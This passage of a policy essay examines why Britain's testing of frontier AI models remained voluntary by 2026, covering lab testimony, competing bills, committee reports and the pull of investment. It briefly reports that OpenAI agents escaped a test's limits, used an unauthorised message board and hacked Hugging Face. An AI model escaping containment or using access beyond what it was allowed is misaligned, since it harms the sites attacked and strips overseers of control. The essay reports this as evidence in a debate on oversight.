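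Delay can prevent a voluntary test even when nobody refuses it. According to Lawfare, an American executive order of June 2026 called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If a lab finishes a model 30 days before launch and American agencies have sole access for the first 25, the British institute has five days to test it. It has none if the Americans ask for more time and the lab keeps to its launch date. A British law could protect the institute's access by forbidding a launch in Britain until its testers had had their ten days. The lab would then have a commercial reason to ask the American agencies to hurry, or to let the two governments test at the same time.

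Such a law would have been most useful for the models of 22 September, assuming the labs wanted to sell them in Britain. It would have let OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the White House's request by saying that they could not enter a large market until the institute had finished testing, which they could not say without the law.

A statute would have done much less about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so a rule that applied to sales in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could write a broader power, covering any model whose maker does business in Britain, but an American company would still have to obey American export controls, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it was willing to use them. A British minister facing an export-control order would still have had to talk to the American government, as happened without a statute.

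## Who pressed for binding law and who resisted it

Conservative ministers had ruled out a new law before the taskforce existed. Labour, which wanted a law, took office in July 2024, but nearly two and a half years later a lab could still refuse to show the institute a model without breaking any British law. The Conservatives' decision alone therefore does not explain why testing stayed voluntary.

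Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would turn the labs' voluntary promises into legal duties. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration, and in June that they had delayed it for at least another year so that a larger bill could also cover copyright. Neither bill had appeared by July 2026, when peers asked about AI legislation and the government offered a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026).

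During the delay, the labs, the safety community and other campaigners described the laws they wanted. Their proposals are the best available evidence of whether labs and safety groups were on the same side.

### What the labs would accept

Four companies gave evidence on 13 October 2026 to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne. According to the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), its planned questions included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require it. The committee also planned to ask whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, such as models deceiving people or getting round safeguards.

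Lord Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, was Anthropic's witness, according to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). His two-year ban on dealing with the government on the company's behalf had ended that summer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also sent senior policy staff.

In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the hearing had revealed "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed. Byrne already thought new rules were necessary, so he was not neutral. But if he was right, the labs had no common position for ministers to adopt. That would be evidence against a single industry lobby, although disagreement among companies over what the law should say can delay legislation as effectively as shared opposition to any law.

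Former employees had spoken an hour earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI over safety, said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, said people inside the company had resisted calling its technology "dangerous", but accepted that its culture might have changed since.

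This is first-hand testimony about selective release of information, one of the channels of influence named by experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. It is also hard to reconcile with the older charge that labs gain from frightening people, because a company that wanted officials to dwell on catastrophe would be unlikely to discourage its staff from using the word "dangerous".

Anthropic has openly asked for legislation. On 4 December its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, told Byrne in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published five principles for AI safety laws. One was to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, so that people stay involved. Such a limit would intrude on a lab's work much more than a test before release would.

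A leaked draft bill for the American Congress shows in more detail what Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft made some safety advocates "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic then promised to rewrite that wording.

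Who has to prove their case can matter more than the tests. Suppose testers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If the lab needed a licence, it would have to satisfy an authority before release, and the doubt would count against it. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, so the same doubt would help the lab. Anthropic wrote the draft for another country, so it is only indirect evidence of what the company wants in Britain.

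In the letter, White also refused Byrne's request for the full version of a report by the testing group METR, which had used Anthropic's internal data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White refused because the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

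Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this reasoning reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition before public safety. That was a little harsh, since safety may also be a reason to keep secret a method that speeds up every rival. But Byrne was now asking for a confidential copy by 11 December, and showing one to a committee of MPs would pose a much smaller risk to safety than publishing it would.

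### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

The safety groups that campaigned in Parliament wanted far more than the labs had offered. In a briefing, ControlAI, which opposes building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), suggested turning the institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards on frontier models. The group's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would go further and prohibit anyone in Britain from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system, with powers to monitor and restrict work that might lead to one.

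The Labour MP Alex Sobel brought a bill of the same name to the Commons on 8 September 2026, as a first step towards international rules. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support.

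Another group, PauseAI UK (2026), told MPs in written evidence that it had helped organise a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 and had coordinated a letter from more than 60 politicians about the promises companies made at Seoul. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking them when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These groups and the labs plainly disagreed about binding law. ControlAI wanted Parliament to outlaw what several labs say they are trying to build, and PauseAI UK was recruiting politicians against one of the labs whose cooperation the institute needs. But Amodei's speed limit and Sobel's prohibition both respond to the fear that AI will improve faster than people can control it, and both apply to developers rather than to the employers and police forces that use AI. The safety community also includes people who work at Anthropic, some of whom may well prefer their employer's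 bill to Sobel's.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledged that activists who value safety more highly than the public does could capture policy. ControlAI and PauseAI UK openly tried to influence policy, but ministers rejected the ban and left the Seoul promises voluntary, so neither group got what it wanted on the main question.

### Rights, work and the human rights committee

Other campaigners focused on the people AI is used on. In April 2024 the TUC published a draft bill on AI at work, which would have required employers to consult staff before introducing high-risk systems and let workers ask a person to review a machine's decision. The bill did not cover testing frontier models.

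Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 for an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. To support it, Holmes (2026) cited 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, which found 89% public support for an independent regulator. The figure suggests that a regulator would not be unpopular, but people seldom object to one in the abstract, and it does not show what they would give up for it. In June 2026, Holmes was still pressing ministers on the case for a bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

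The Ada Lovelace Institute also found Labour's original plan too limited. Michael Birtwistle, who leads its law and policy work, raised the promised bill's delay and narrow scope in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). A bill that covered only a handful of labs would have given the safety community much of what it wanted, but would have done little to meet the TUC's demands.

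The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for the rest. Its examples were sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners in ways that fall hardest on ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, and facial recognition in public places.

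The committee's comments on liability could affect the labs more than a testing law would. It thought developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. For example, a warehouse firm's software, built on a lab's model, might wrongly mark a worker as a thief. If the contracts put all the liability on the firm, the lab loses nothing. The committee wanted responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In some cases that would be the lab, which could then face thousands of such claims even if its model had passed an evaluation for biological weapons.

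Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, presented a bill about superintelligence and published a report about discrimination and privacy within a week of each other. He pursued both subjects, although critics of the Bletchley Park summit had feared that attention to superintelligence would come at the expense of discrimination and privacy.

### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

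Byrne's committee published its own report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Before release, Britain had no definition of acceptable harm, no legal power to obtain a model, no independent verification of labs' safety claims, and no requirement for evidence that a model is safe.
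- Inside the labs, controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models were insufficient, as was protection for whistleblowers.
- At release, the state had no power to restrict or halt deployment, and safeguards were too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
- After something goes wrong, labs had no duty to report incidents, and the routes to compensation were inadequate.

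The MPs praised the institute but wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety. Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute two months earlier. Guaranteeing action is harder than guaranteeing access or disclosure, because a law that only gave testers access would leave the company free to ignore what they found. The committee concluded that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

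Rather than rely on one statute, it suggested combining targeted rules for known risks with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. This programme addressed the concerns of both the safety community and the rights groups. It also gave ministers so much to do that a government wanting to delay could cite the amount of work as a reason.

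The proposals differ most in who would have the final decision.

| Proposal | What would stop a model or a use | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft American bill | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request |
| ControlAI's briefing | Failure to meet safety standards | The institute, as a regulator |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | A ban on superintelligence | Parliament, in advance |
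| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A ban on the worst uses, and rules for others | Parliament and a new regulator |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Risk beyond what society should accept | The government, answerable to Parliament |
| British policy in December 2026 | The lab's own judgement | The lab |

### Whether the testers should also enforce the law

ControlAI would give the new powers to the institute, while the human rights committee wanted a new body to hold them. Byrne's committee noted that the institute is "not a regulator" and that its work had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, both of which the committee wanted to protect. Giving the legal powers to a different body could help protect them.

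Aviation provides a precedent for separating investigation from enforcement. Britain's air accident investigators are separate from the Civil Aviation Authority, which licenses airlines and can punish them. The investigators look for causes rather than blame, and the law restricts how others may use the statements witnesses give them. A pilot can therefore admit a mistake to them more freely than to the body that issues her licence. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab who notices that a safeguard fails in very long conversations might tell a researcher at the institute, but hesitate if that researcher could fine her employer.

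A new regulator separate from the institute would need its own experts on frontier models, and the institute already struggles to match the labs' pay. If the regulator relied on the institute's tests instead, the labs would soon treat talking to the institute as talking to the regulator, unless the law protected some of what they disclosed. The institute also has a diplomatic job, which Taylor (2026) describes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

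Another reason for a separate body is its independence from ministers. The institute is part of the government, which wants the labs to invest in Britain. A regulator with its own statute would find it easier to halt a release when a minister was hoping to announce a data centre.

### The government's reasons for waiting

Ministers have defended voluntary testing mainly by arguing that most AI needs a different kind of regulation. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, answered that Britain should regulate "the vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to gather evidence for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament. The MP had asked about the small minority of systems with dangerous abilities, while Narayan's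 answer better suits ordinary software, such as programs that screen job applicants.

The question became more pressing in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah described the incident in the letter to Narayan in which she also questioned Clifford's move to Anthropic. Writing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

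Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the summer's incidents had all occurred in testing or development environments, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He listed £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, along with a cyber security bill, but announced no law on testing models.

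Britain may not need new technical standards if well-known precautions would have prevented the incidents. But the labs knew of these precautions and did not take them, which is a common reason for making precautions compulsory. The institute also had an incident, so carelessness was not confined to companies. The agents escaped during testing and development, so a law that applied only when a lab released a model would have applied too late. Byrne's committee later listed containment and internal deployment as a separate gap.

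Narayan also argued that no country could deal with these risks alone. The committee acknowledged the same difficulty, since American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction build most of the leading models. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, made international agreement central to the policy. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He had just received a letter from the institute warning that labs were using AI to build their next models, and he read part of it to MPs (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

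The proposed agreement covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Britain will be well placed to promote the agreement when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But the United States and China are both members, and either could delay a British law by refusing to agree. Ministers could instead have passed a modest law on access to models and offered it to other countries as an example.

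The government had not settled its own view either. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne said officials admitted three weeks later that ministers had not decided how or when to act. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, quoted in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), gave an assurance that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". By then this was true again, after the gap in September.

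### Investment and the change of name

Fear of losing investment could have kept testing voluntary without any influence from the safety community. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, in the same announcement, publicised a partnership with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. OpenAI signed a similar agreement in July, covering public services, possible investment in British data centres and the sharing of technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind followed in December with plans for an automated laboratory and early access to its scientific tools for British researchers.

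These agreements were not legally binding, and they included cooperation on safety as well as growth. But they meant the government was asking the labs to submit to its tests while also hoping they would build data centres, hire staff and improve public services. An official who proposed a strict testing law now had to consider how it might affect the labs' willingness to do those things.

The AI Now Institute criticised the change of name, and so did an MP in the December 2025 debate, who wanted ministers to give safety and security equal importance, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). The government had once interpreted AI safety as preventing harm from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate", according to Rough's briefing for MPs, *AI safety* (2026). Security usually means protection against someone who intends harm, so it would not normally cover a bank's software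 unfairly refusing loans.

The new name's narrower remit may have suited the labs, and the name also suited a government trying to get on with Washington. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Either motive, or both, could explain the timing.

The government publishes lists of ministers' meetings, usually with a date, an organisation and a few words about the purpose. In August 2025 the Guardian used these lists to report that Kyle had dined with Sam Altman in March and April. It also reported that they had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, at a cost of up to £2 billion, although Kyle apparently never took the idea seriously. This is good evidence that Altman had access to Kyle and that their conversation readily turned to sales, but the lists do not record what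 anyone said about a bill.

Ministers also publicly linked AI to growth. In the same December debate on safety, the minister mentioned growth zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east, according to Parallel Parliament's *ai safety* (2025). He was answering an MP's question about growth, but he began by saying that AI would lead the country's future prosperity. A minister who believes that has his own reason to avoid a law that might drive the labs away.

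The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this kind of influence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Governments need businesses to invest, because voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation. Officials therefore anticipate what businesses want, so a company may get its way without asking. Some people around Burnham seem to have noticed the danger of depending on a few foreign companies. At a hearing on 8 July 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne said Burnham's team was worried about a US-centric model.

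Influence of this kind would explain a weak policy better than cultural capture does, because it does not depend on former lab employees helping to make policy or on officials believing that AI could cause human extinction. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires the industry to act, so this influence would meet it only if a lab deliberately linked its investment to the fate of the bill.

### The evidence of lobbying against a bill

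British politicians have cited a California safety bill as an example of open opposition, and it is the case most often used against the labs. The MP in the December debate said that "intense lobbying" had killed the bill despite strong public support. OpenAI, Google and Meta did publicly oppose it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. But the labs were divided. Anthropic asked for changes and, after winning some, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

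The labs' meetings with government, their partnership agreements and their hiring of former officials are on record, but no published letter or minute shows a lab asking British ministers to abandon Labour's bill or threatening to withdraw investment because of it. The safety groups' lobbying is better documented, partly because campaigners publicise it, while a company's policy team can do most of its work in private.

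The only reported reason for the February 2025 delay is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. The labs could have influenced the delay indirectly by persuading the Trump administration to oppose foreign regulation, but ministers could equally have been worried about tariffs and defence. The wish to stay close to Washington explains less about 2026, when the American government was itself vetting new models before release and a British testing law would no longer have looked so unusual.

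The most useful records would date from between November 2024, when Kyle promised to make the labs' commitments binding, and February 2025, when the Guardian reported the bill's delay. If officials had a draft ready and a lab objected to its testing powers in that period, the department should still have the correspondence on file. It should also have any advice that the bill would offend the new administration in Washington.
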